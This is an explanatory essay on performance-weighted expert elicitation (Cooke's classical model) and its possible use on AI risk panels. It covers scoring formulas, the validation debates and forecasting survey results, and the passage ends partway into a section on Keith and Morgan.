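# Which AI experts performance weighting would empower, and whether that is legitimate

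## How scores on test questions become influence over a risk estimate

Expert elicitation is the practice of collecting numerical probabilities from specialists when measurement and modelling cannot supply an answer. Nuclear engineers were early users. In a 1975 study of reactor safety, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it questioned its experts and opened the procedure to scientific review. The experts disagreed widely, which is a practical problem because decision-makers usually need a single number or distribution. Equal weighting combines the experts' answers by giving each expert the same influence. Performance weighting gives each expert influence according to their score on test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

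The best-known version of performance weighting is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, proposed with colleagues in 1988 and described in a 1991 book. Analysts have since used it in volcanology, public health, ecology and investment banking (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). In 2017 the US National Academies recommended it for work on the social cost of carbon.

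AI risk estimates look like a natural next use for performance weighting, because data are scarce, experts disagree widely, and regulators increasingly want numbers. A panel that adopted it would give some kinds of AI expert more influence and others less. Which kinds gain, and whether those who lose influence could fairly complain, depends first on how the weights are calculated.

### Scoring the experts

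Each expert answers two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the panel exists to answer. Seed questions come from the same field, but the experts don't know the answers, and the analysts either know them already or will learn them during the study. Analysts can draw seed questions from an unpublished dataset or an official report due next month. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because, as Colson and Cooke note, experts answer them no better than laypeople, and success on them does not predict success in the expert's own field.

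An expert answers every question with three numbers, her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, instead of one best guess. Suppose a seed question is about the top score on a coding benchmark two months from now, and she answers 60, 70 and 85. She has claimed a 5% chance that the score will be below 60, a 45% chance that it will be between 60 and 70, a 45% chance that it will be between 70 and 85, and a 5% chance that it will be above 85.

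Those four probabilities, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), are the same for every expert and every question, so an analyst can score dollars, dates and percentages together. When the true answers are in, the analyst counts how many landed in each of the four ranges and divides by the number of seed questions, N. The result is a set of observed shares, s. The gap between s and p is

I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p),

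summed over the four ranges, with an empty range counting as zero. The quantity is zero when the shares match p exactly, and it grows as they part. If the expert's probabilities are right, and the seeds are independent of one another, then 2N·I(s, p) behaves approximately like a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the chance that such a variable exceeds the value the expert actually got:

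statistical accuracy = P(χ²₃ > 2N·I(s, p)).

This is the p-value of an ordinary hypothesis test, which the classical model uses as a grade.

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and five of the true values fall between her 5% quantile and her median and five between her median and her 95% quantile. Her s is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), so I(s, p) is ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.105. Multiplying by 20 gives 2.11, and a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds that with probability 0.55, which is her score. She gets less than the top score even though every true value fell inside her 90% ranges, because someone whose 90% ranges are right should miss about one time in ten. Other splits of ten seeds score as follows.

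| Truths below 5%, 5–50%, 50–95%, above 95% | 2N·I(s, p) | Statistical accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-4-4-1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0-5-5-0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2-3-3-2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3-2-2-3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0-0-8-2 | 14.8 | 0.002 |
| 4-1-1-4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Suppose we count how many true values fall below an expert's 90% range, between its bottom and the median, between the median and its top, and above it. Splits of 1-4-4-1 and 0-0-8-2 both leave two true values outside the range, but the first scores about 400 times as high as the second. In the second, every true value is above the expert's median, as happens when a forecaster keeps expecting slower AI progress than occurs.

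Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that no split of ten seeds matches p exactly, so the best available score is 0.83. They also warn against reading much into differences near the top of the scale. In their example, two experts give identical 90% ranges on ten seeds, but one expert's medians exactly match the true value four times. By convention, an exact match counts as falling in the range below the median, so her split becomes 1-6-2-1 and her score drops to 0.39. Hanea and Nane regard both experts as well calibrated. But the weights use the exact scores, so, information scores aside, she would get about half her colleague's influence because four of her medians were exactly right.

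Very wide ranges can earn a decent accuracy score while telling a decision maker almost nothing, which is why the model has a second score. For each question the analyst marks out a background range, from the lowest to the highest value that any expert named or that came true, plus 10% at either end. Writing r for the fraction of that background covered by each of the expert's four ranges, her information on the question is

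Σ p ln(p/r),

and her information score is the average over the seeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55 and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. Oddly, 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, although the 90% range is three times as wide as in the 40-50-60 case, because 45% of the probability sits between 15 and 17. The score tracks how concentrated the probability is. It also depends on the company: one colleague with an extravagantly wide answer stretches the background range and so raises the information scores of everyone who stayed narrow.

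The weight is the product of the two scores, with a floor:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy is at least α; otherwise zero.

The analyst scales the weights to sum to 1 and uses them to average the experts' distributions. To set the cut-off α, software first pools all the experts, then drops the least accurate one at a time until only the best remains. It scores each pooled estimate on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of accuracy and informativeness. The cut-off also means that, with enough seed questions, an expert does best on average by stating what she really believes.

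### Why the weight collects on one or two people

Colson and Cooke report that, within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by several orders of magnitude. When the two are multiplied, the weights therefore depend almost entirely on accuracy. If the 0-5-5-0 expert has an information score of 1 and a 3-2-2-3 colleague has a score of 3 for much tighter ranges, the products are 0.55 and 0.005, and the colleague gets about 1% of the weight. Choosing the cut-off then often reduces that to zero. In 15 of 33 classical-model studies from 2006 to early 2015, a single expert got all the weight (13 if the weights could vary by question).

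In a panel on invasive species in the Great Lakes, performance weighting changed how certain the panel was more than what it estimated. Nine specialists answered thirteen seed questions, and their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Two of them received all the weight. The performance-weighted pool scored 0.928 for accuracy, compared with 0.044 for the equally weighted pool. The two pools gave similar medians for the damage and differed mainly in their 90% ranges, which were on average 34% wider under equal weighting. AI risk is a harder case because the experts' central estimates are far apart.

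The expert who gets the most weight may still have scored badly. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo 2026) recomputed the scores in 45 published studies and found that 75% of the 453 experts fell below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. In one study, on political violence, all fifteen experts with complete answers scored below 0.001, and the model put 98% of the weight on one of them. Hanea and Nane think that when everyone on a panel scores this badly, equal weighting is a much better choice than loosening the test until more experts pass.

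An expert with zero weight can still influence the result in a limited way. In a 2013 panel on sea-level rise from the ice sheets, two experts carried all the weight, but removing one of the zero-weighted experts cut the pool's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. This happened because all the experts' answers help set the background ranges, even though that expert's own probabilities on the target questions received no weight.

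The seeds may also not be independent, which is probably a serious problem for AI. If a dozen seeds share a common cause, one surprise can push all their answers into the same range, making even an expert with sound probabilities look badly calibrated. A single new generation of models, for example, may raise scores on a dozen AI benchmarks at once. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in three social-science studies carried the information of only 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimate depends on the assumptions.

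Another problem is that analysts use the classical model almost entirely for continuous quantities, whereas the target question for an AI risk panel is usually how probable a single event is. Cooke's book includes a version for such events, but Hanea and Nane describe it as rarely applied, absent from the standard software and needing many more seeds. They also advise using exactly the same format for seed and target questions, because skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. A panel on AI catastrophe could collect a long list of yes-or-no seeds, or recast its target as a quantity such as deaths in a given decade. It could also ignore the advice and apply weights based on quantity questions to probability estimates.

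### Four kinds of AI expert

Superforecasters are generalists with top records on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics, in earlier forecasting tournaments. They claim expertise in forecasting method, which includes judging how often events of a given kind occur, how far to revise an estimate on new evidence, and when to distrust a vivid story.

Trend extrapolators forecast AI by extending measured series, such as the computing power behind new models or their benchmark scores. They hold that these series have been regular enough that extending them beats anyone's intuition. One widely used series, from the AI-agent testing organisation METR, tracks the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round of questions on that series from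 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey the institute began in 2025.

Machine-learning practitioners build the systems and claim to know first-hand what current methods can do and where they fail, including abilities and failures that benchmarks have not yet detected.

Discontinuity theorists expect AI capability or danger to change abruptly, which would make past trends misleading. One mechanism they point to is AI that does AI research, with each system speeding up work on its successor. Some experts believe this will lead to an explosion of capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of LEAP questions about that possibility. Discontinuity theorists claim to understand a mechanism that has not yet played out fully, and that understanding is hard to test with seed questions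 that resolve next month.

These are sources of confidence more than camps. A researcher at an AI company may train models, track the task-length trend, and expect that trend to steepen once AI systems take over the research. A superforecaster may base an AI forecast entirely on published curves. The big surveys do not sort people by these sources either. LEAP's experts (339 at its founding, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) come from industry, academia and policy, and the published comparisons compare experts as a single group with superforecasters.

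The classical model weights individual experts, so a group's influence is the sum of its members' weights. Under equal weighting, that sum depends on how many seats the organisers gave the group. Under performance weighting with a cut-off, a group may determine the whole estimate because one member did well on ten questions, while colleagues who reason the same way get no weight.

### What the weights could change

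The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI domain expert gave about 3%, eight times as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants argued with each other for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither group materially changed the other's views.

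If the two medians were two people's estimates, weighting them equally would give a pooled estimate of 1.7%. Giving the superforecaster 95% of the weight would lower it to 0.5%, while giving the domain expert 95% would raise it to 2.9%. Weights this uneven are ordinary in the classical model, so scores on the seed questions could change the pooled estimate more than fivefold without anyone changing their mind.

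Part of the gap is about when advanced AI will arrive. XPT superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Seed questions about the pace of progress are therefore relevant to part of the dispute, but they provide less evidence about how dangerous such systems would be once built.

Estimates for other outcomes need to be handled separately, because "catastrophe" covers very different events. In the XPT it meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median probability of that happening by 2100, from any cause and not only AI, as 20% among domain experts and 9% among superforecasters. LEAP uses nearly the same threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri,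 Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale.

Experts and superforecasters now give similar estimates for smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their forecasts from the LEAP round of May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, higher than the median expert's 62%. Both groups also gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

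| Outcome | Source | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters 0.38%; domain experts about 3% |
| AI-related death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |
| More than a million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, within five years | Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Experts 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities |
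| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event, by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts 62%; superforecasters 70%; public 35% |

The bottom row does not show that the dispute in the top row has faded, because the surveys were taken four years apart and covered different people. Two forecasters can also agree that AI will probably cause a deadly infrastructure failure while giving probabilities of human extinction that differ eightfold. In that case, reweighting them would barely change the combined estimate for the infrastructure failure but would greatly change the one for extinction.

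### How AI risk panels pool answers today

Organisers of AI risk panels mostly run a structured discussion and then take an unweighted median or mean. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. Saeri and colleagues took 272 experts through three such rounds and reported panel means. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguity and share evidence. They don't have to agree, because analysts combine their answers mathematically.

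In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran an IDEA workshop on one step of a cyberattack. They told cybersecurity specialists that a criminal group has a 25% chance of building working malware unaided, and asked how far language models of rising ability would raise that chance. The specialists estimated 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with models able to solve every task in a hacking benchmark. Seven people answered every question. The analysts excluded two experts' answers after confirming that those experts had misread the question, so an unweighted panel can also give someone zero weight. The analysts made this decision by judgment and reported it openly, whereas the classical model would have used a score.

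Later work from the same organisation, SaferAI, keeps the protocol but collects more information from each expert. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, collect a most likely value and a confidence interval for each parameter, then sample across all the experts to produce a distribution for total harm. They are also trying out language models as estimators, because few people know both AI and the relevant risk domain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) checks whether experts who differed from the panel's consensus also reported more uncertainty. One expert appeared to have ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task under a given risk factor, however hard the task. This kind of check can catch carelessness, but it cannot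 identify an expert who is right when the consensus is wrong, which is the purpose of seed questions.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that performance weighting is standard in other high-stakes fields, but searches of the literature published up to December 2026 found no panel of human experts on AI risk with classical-model weights. Someone may have run one privately. The nearest published case used language models as panellists. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), a mixed panel of models with Cooke-style weights answered 85.9% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice exam when given five seed questions per subject, and 87.4% when given fifty. An exam has an answer key for its target questions as well as its seed questions, so the result is weak evidence about how such weights would work for risk estimates.

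A human version could use questions from the XPT, since 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* came out. No settled standard rules this out. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what that is.

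The XPT and LEAP headline figures are medians, but the classical model produces an average. If five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%, the median is 0.4% and the mean is 4.7%. Switching from the median to the mean multiplies the estimate by about twelve, even though every expert still has equal influence. A fair test of performance weights on an AI panel would therefore have to compare them with the equally weighted mean, not the published median.

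## The case for letting scores set the weights

Analysts in other fields have compared performance weighting with equal weighting dozens of times. Cooke and his collaborators, who made most of these comparisons, think the results clearly favour performance weighting. Their case begins with a view about when an expert's probability should count as evidence.

### Experts as hypotheses

Standard decision theory puts few limits on what a rational person may believe. An expert who gives human extinction from AI a 0.01% chance and one who gives it 90% can both be coherent. Cooke wants a stricter standard for public decisions. He told Nane and Hanea (2021), in *Building on Foundations*, that the task is to add restrictions from science, so that one person's probabilities are no longer as good as anyone else's.

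Cooke requires that data be able to count against the expert. Her stated quantiles amount to a claim, which the answers to the seed questions can contradict. If her 90% ranges are right, three or more of ten true values will fall outside them about 7% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time. An expert with five misses may have been very unlucky, but her probabilities are more likely to be wrong. Cooke calls this requirement empirical control and compares it to Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation.

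Cooke sets three other conditions. Anyone must be able to reproduce every step of the calculation (traceability). The organisers must not judge the experts before seeing their scores (fairness). The scoring rule must give experts no reason to misstate their beliefs (neutrality). He calls all four conditions necessary but not sufficient.

Experts on such a panel agree in advance to let the procedure produce the panel's answer, though they don't have to believe it. A discontinuity theorist given zero weight could still say that the risk is 30%, but to disown the panel's figure she would have to show that the organisers had broken one of the conditions, or how they could have met it better. Cooke calls this arrangement a rational consensus.

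The formula is fixed in advance, but analysts still choose the seed questions and background ranges, and the software sets the cut-off only after it has the scores. Cooke defends this by arguing that combining experts is an engineering problem. A bicycle obeys Newton's laws, he says, but nobody can derive the best bicycle from them. He wants the software to let analysts vary each arbitrary choice and see how much the answer changes.

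The formula ignores reputation, seniority and citations, and some evidence supports leaving them out. Willy Aspinall, who took the classical model into volcanology and argued for it in *Nature* in 2010, found with Cooke that experts' ratings of one another matched their scores poorly. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review also describes a study of six panels by Mark Burgman and colleagues, in which peer ratings tracked years of experience and publication records but not performance. In another study, weighting experts by citations produced pools with "unacceptably low" accuracy. On this view, an AI researcher's influence should depend on her answers to the seed questions, even if she has won a Turing Award.

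### Why honesty is meant to pay

Some obvious scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose an expert thinks an event is 70% likely, and her influence will be proportional to her score, which is the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she reports 100%, it is 0.7. Under a *strictly proper* scoring rule, she maximises her expected score only by reporting what she believes.

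The classical model has this property in the long run. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives a proof that an expert whose stated probabilities differ from her beliefs should expect her accuracy score to fall towards zero as the seeds accumulate. The information score has an upper limit, so narrow ranges can't make up for the loss. Cooke also explains that analysts don't search for the weights that make the pool score best because, on real data, such weights often bear little relation to how well each expert did, and because experts could tilt their answers to get the result they wanted.

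Scores on ten seeds can differ from scores in the long run, though. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, imagined a badly overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. On five seeds, she has a 24% chance of a higher accuracy score than a perfectly calibrated colleague. On ten seeds, that chance is 14%, and her score falls below 0.05 only about half the time.

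The incentive also covers only the seed questions. Nobody scores the answer to a target question that never resolves, so an expert who earned her weight honestly could still slant the answer that matters. One common version of the model may make this easier, because it recalculates the weights for each question from how concentrated each expert's ranges are. This lets an expert lower her weight where she knows less, but she could also raise it on the target question by giving a narrow range. Cooke says that gaming is possible in theory but would be easy to spot, and that he and his colleagues suspected only one expert across all his applications of letting business interests influence the answers. Experts on AI risk often have public positions, and some have employers or shares, so an AI panel would probably face more of this.

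Forecasting tournaments usually use the Brier score instead, which rates each probability separately and adds up the results. The Good Judgment Project used it to pick superforecasters. Cooke counts that selection as performance weighting, since it gave zero weight to about 98% of the participants, but he objects to the rule. In his example, two forecasters predict rain on 1,000 days, each using the same ten probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. It rains on 5% of the first forecaster's 5% days, 15% of her 15% days, and so on. For the second, it never rains when she says less than 50% and always rains when she says more. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, yet she scores better on a quadratic rule equivalent to Brier's, 0.835 against 0.665.

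Cooke sees this as a defect. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would rather have the second forecaster, who was never on the wrong side of 50%. The disagreement matters for an AI panel because a superforecaster's record consists largely of Brier scores, and good Brier scores do not guarantee a high score for statistical accuracy.

"Impartial" here means only that the organisers apply one rule to everybody, whatever their standing. Experts can still end up with unequal influence, and the seed questions may suit some schools of thought better than others. An expert who receives zero weight is not necessarily incompetent. Cooke points out that the software often drops people with good scores because a smaller group already captures what they would add.

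### How experts and pools score

The largest collection of results is in Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. It covers 49 panels since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05 for accuracy, the same share as in Calleo's recalculation. In the 33 panels finished by March 2015, about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001, and in a fifth of those panels no expert scored above 0.05.

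Pools do much better than their members. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists scores for those 33 panels. The equally weighted pool scores below 0.05 in only one panel, and the standard performance-weighted pool in two. Averaging experts who disagree produces a wide distribution, which usually contains the truth. The complaint against equal weighting is therefore that its pools are often too vague to be much use, not that they are generally inaccurate.

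Performance weighting gave the better product of accuracy and information in 31 of the 33 panels when tested on the seed questions that set the weights. That is a weak test, because the method picks experts for doing well on those same questions. A proper test needs questions that weren't used to choose the weights.

### Clemen's challenge

In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested performance weighting on 14 of the 45 panels then available. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked how well the pool predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 panels, which isn't good evidence that the weights helped or that they didn't. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would still win at least nine panels about one time in five. If it really won in 80% of panels, a sample of 14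 would show nine wins or fewer about one time in eight.

Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert does better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the weight of the second, which raises the pool's probability of heads to 68%. The analyst then scores this pool on the missing tail, to which it gave a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. Over ten tosses, the weighted pool's likelihood is about a hundredth of the equal-weight pool's.

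Real weights can be just as unstable. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which of the 23 seeds Cooke removed. The bias is real and probably isn't confined to Clemen's method. Holding back two seeds out of ten also shifts weight towards experts who did badly on the missing ones. If so, Cooke's own later tests are also somewhat biased against performance weighting.

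Other analysts got mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 panels, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. When Cooke compared their first set of scores with the published ones, he found large discrepancies, and for six panels he couldn't tell which study they had used. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues divided the seeds in 62 panels in every possible way, using one part to set the weights and the other to test them. Performance weighting did better in 45 of the panels.

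Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in Eggstaff's code, checked it against the standard software, and chose to hold back a fifth of the seeds for testing. Ten seeds can be split 45 ways into eight for setting the weights and two for testing, and they averaged the scores over all 45. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of 33 panels. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to all 49 panels, and it scored higher in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least that many wins would be about two in ten million.

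Here, the winning pool is the one with the higher product of accuracy and information. On accuracy alone, the performance-weighted pools did worse on the held-out seeds, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting. They won because they were more concentrated, which raised their information scores. Cooke and colleagues think the loss of accuracy is worthwhile, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, and doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. It is worthwhile for someone choosing between flood defences who can't act on a very wide range. A regulator who mainly fears an outcome the panel had almost ruled out might prefer the wider, equally weighted pool.

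The gain also depends heavily on having at least one good expert. In panels where the best expert scored above 0.5 for accuracy, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was on average 2.1 times that of the equally weighted pool. In the other panels, it averaged 1.2 times. In a panel on surgical procedures, whose best expert scored 0.03 for accuracy, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was less than half that of the equally weighted pool.

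Even a good average result is weak evidence for any particular set of weights. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights from 13 seeds at a time, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 combinations. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which seeds were used. Cooke and colleagues accept that the tests support the method and not a specific set of weights. An expert who received no weight could fairly object that changing three questions might have given her all of it.

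Cooke's side now has the stronger argument on the narrow statistical question. Performance weighting usually beats equal weighting on held-out seed questions when the score is accuracy times information. But the largest favourable analyses come from Cooke and people who have published with him, and they use his scoring rule. A critic who cares mostly about accuracy can cite the same data for equal weighting.

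### Whether the differences are noise

Another objection is that the scores mostly reflect luck. An expert may have been tired, or the seed questions may have happened to suit her. Cooke and colleagues call this the *random expert hypothesis*. To test it, they shuffled the answers to each seed question among the experts on a panel, 1,000 times per panel. Each shuffle produced imaginary experts, who had one real person's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on. If skill doesn't persist from question to question, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones.

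Chance alone doesn't explain the differences between experts' scores across these panels. If it did, the experts' average accuracy would exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 panels, but it did so in 20. The real panels also had higher best scores, lower worst scores and more spread than chance would produce. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance may still explain the differences in about a fifth of panels, where the experts are about equally good or equally bad.

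This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at answering a given set of seed questions. It does not distinguish a lasting lack of skill from a bad day, which could spoil all of an expert's answers in a session. Cooke and colleagues treat the result as a refutation of equal weighting, which goes too far. Averaging can cancel out errors even when the experts differ in skill, and weights estimated from ten questions add new errors.

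### What the 43% and 29% figures compare

Supporters of performance weighting also cite improvements of 43% and 29% in prediction error, from a draft by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. Both figures are gains over a cruder baseline than ordinary equal weighting, one that averages the experts' medians and ignores the rest of their distributions.

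| Prediction | Improvement over the plain average of medians, 2019 draft | Same, 2020 article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance-weighted average of the medians | 43% | – |
| Median of the equally weighted distribution | 29% | 46% |
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58% | 65% |

So the 29% is what analysts gain by averaging experts' whole distributions instead of their medians, without any performance weighting. For example, one panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted pooled distributions were both close to 200.

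The percentages are also ratios of errors. An improvement of 65% means that the baseline's error was 1.65 times as large, so the error fell by about 39%. The last two rows differ only in the weights. In the 2020 article, 1.65 divided by 1.46 is 1.13, so the equally weighted pool's errors were about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's. This gain is useful but modest, and some of it may come from testing the weights on the questions that set them, because Cooke and colleagues describe no held-out split for these figures.

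Eggstaff and colleagues tested performance weighting on held-out questions and found that the truth was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions reuse the same few hundred questions in different combinations, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

### What the tests cover

Nearly all of this evidence comes from using some seed questions to set the weights and others to test them. Analysts later learned the answers to target questions in only 2 of the 45 older panels, and in none of the 33 that followed. The held-out seeds came from the same field as the ones that set the weights, and the experts usually answered both in one session. The 49 panels covered topics such as volcanoes, invasive carp, airport safety, enrolment in child health insurance and food prices after Brexit. None was about AI, and no held-out question was about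 an unprecedented catastrophe.

When people doubt that seeds can stand in for targets, Cooke's standard reply is to ask them to imagine two experts, one who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was wildly overconfident. Would they give both equal weight on the question they care about? Most people wouldn't, at least when the questions are alike. But this reply relies on intuition about whether performance on seeds carries over to targets, where data are lacking.

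Colson and Cooke themselves limit where the method applies. Their ideal target is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which researchers could measure in principle and have often measured in other species. They rule out subjects with no relevant science or measurements. They also cite the risk analyst Granger Morgan's warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on what companies and governments do, so anyone proposing to weight experts on it would first have to show that such expertise exists.

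## The case for equal weights, or for no pooling at all

People who reject performance weighting usually take one of two positions. Some would still pool the experts' estimates but give each expert equal weight. Others think nobody should pool experts' answers when the experts disagree about how the world works. Some of the arguments against pooling also count against equal weights.

### Why a simple average is hard to beat

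The mean of a panel's forecasts is nearly always better than the forecast of its average member, because some members guess too high, others guess too low, and the errors partly cancel. According to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), the benefit depends on how expert the members are and how independent their errors are, and a less expert panel can win if its members err independently. If n equally skilled people each have an average squared error of v, no overall bias, and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the average squared error of their mean is

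v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If five experts each have an error variance of v = 1 and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ = 0.6, their equally weighted average has an error variance of 0.68. Five weaker forecasters with v = 2 and ρ = 0.1 have a lower error variance when averaged the same way, at 0.56.

The classical model scores experts one at a time, and their joint performance matters only when the software picks the cut-off. On an AI panel, two trend extrapolators who both rely on METR's task-length series could therefore get the highest scores on the seed questions and then make the same mistake on the target question.

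Weights based on a few questions are also noisy. Huang, Broomell and Golman explain in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that small samples often produce unstable weights, and that a simple average then does better than a weighted one. Suppose two experts make independent, unbiased errors, with average squared errors of 1 and 1.5. A simple average of their answers has an expected squared error of 0.625. The best possible weights, 60% and 40%, lower that only to 0.6. But the analyst has to estimate the weights from test questions. If she has ten questions and weights each expert by the inverse of the squared error she observes, the expected squared error is about 0.65, which is worse than the simple average. She needs a little over twenty questions to match the simple average.

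If the second expert's average squared error were 4 in the same example, ten questions would be enough for weighting to help. The weighted average would have an average squared error of about 0.86, compared with 1.25 for the simple average. So the case for equal weights is strongest when the experts are about equally good. Cooke's shuffling test found real differences in skill on many panels, but nobody has run it on a panel about AI risk. Classical-model weights also vary far more than the weights in this example, as the ice-sheet panel showed, so experts must differ more in skill for those weights to improve on equal ones.

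The exchange between Clemen and Cooke did not end the argument. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, still describes the merits of performance weights as a matter of disagreement.

### Whom the panel represents

Some panels exist to report what a field thinks. In the 1990s Robert Budnitz and colleagues designed a procedure for such panels to use in assessing earthquake hazards. The experts hear advocates of rival models, evaluate the whole range of views, and advise on how to represent the scientific community's position. If two members of such a panel received all the weight, the result would reflect their views rather than the field's.

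A TU Delft course has a made-up example with three experts whose weights are 0.009, 0.417 and 0.574. Their median estimates of the share of Dutch adults who will eat fruit daily in 2025 are 68%, 55% and 52%, respectively. The plain average is 58%. The weighted average is 53%, almost exactly what it would be without the first expert. Even if the weights are excellent, an official who presented 53% as the view of three experts would be misleading people.

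Equal weighting has a similar problem at an earlier stage, because whoever picks the panel decides how many seats each school of thought gets. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a Forecasting Research Institute study that compared two groups of forecasters. The "skeptics" put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the "concerned" group put it at 25%. An equally weighted panel of eight typical skeptics and two typical concerned forecasters would give 5%, or 20% with the numbers reversed.

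In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame retardants, the organisers concede that the mix of experts almost certainly affected the outcome. Giving equal weight to each school of thought, instead of each person, would make the number of experts in each school matter less, but someone would have to decide how many schools there are.

Defenders of performance weighting can fairly say that equal weights are also a choice, which organisers rarely have to justify. But performance weighting gives organisers more power, because they still choose the panel and also choose the seed questions.

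### Keith and Morgan on keeping experts apart

Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 climate experts for a 1995 study. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), Keith argued against routinely combining experts' judgments. He, Morgan and others restated the argument in the US Climate Change Science Program's *Best practice approaches for characterizing, communicating, and incorporating scientific uncertainty in decisionmaking* (2009).

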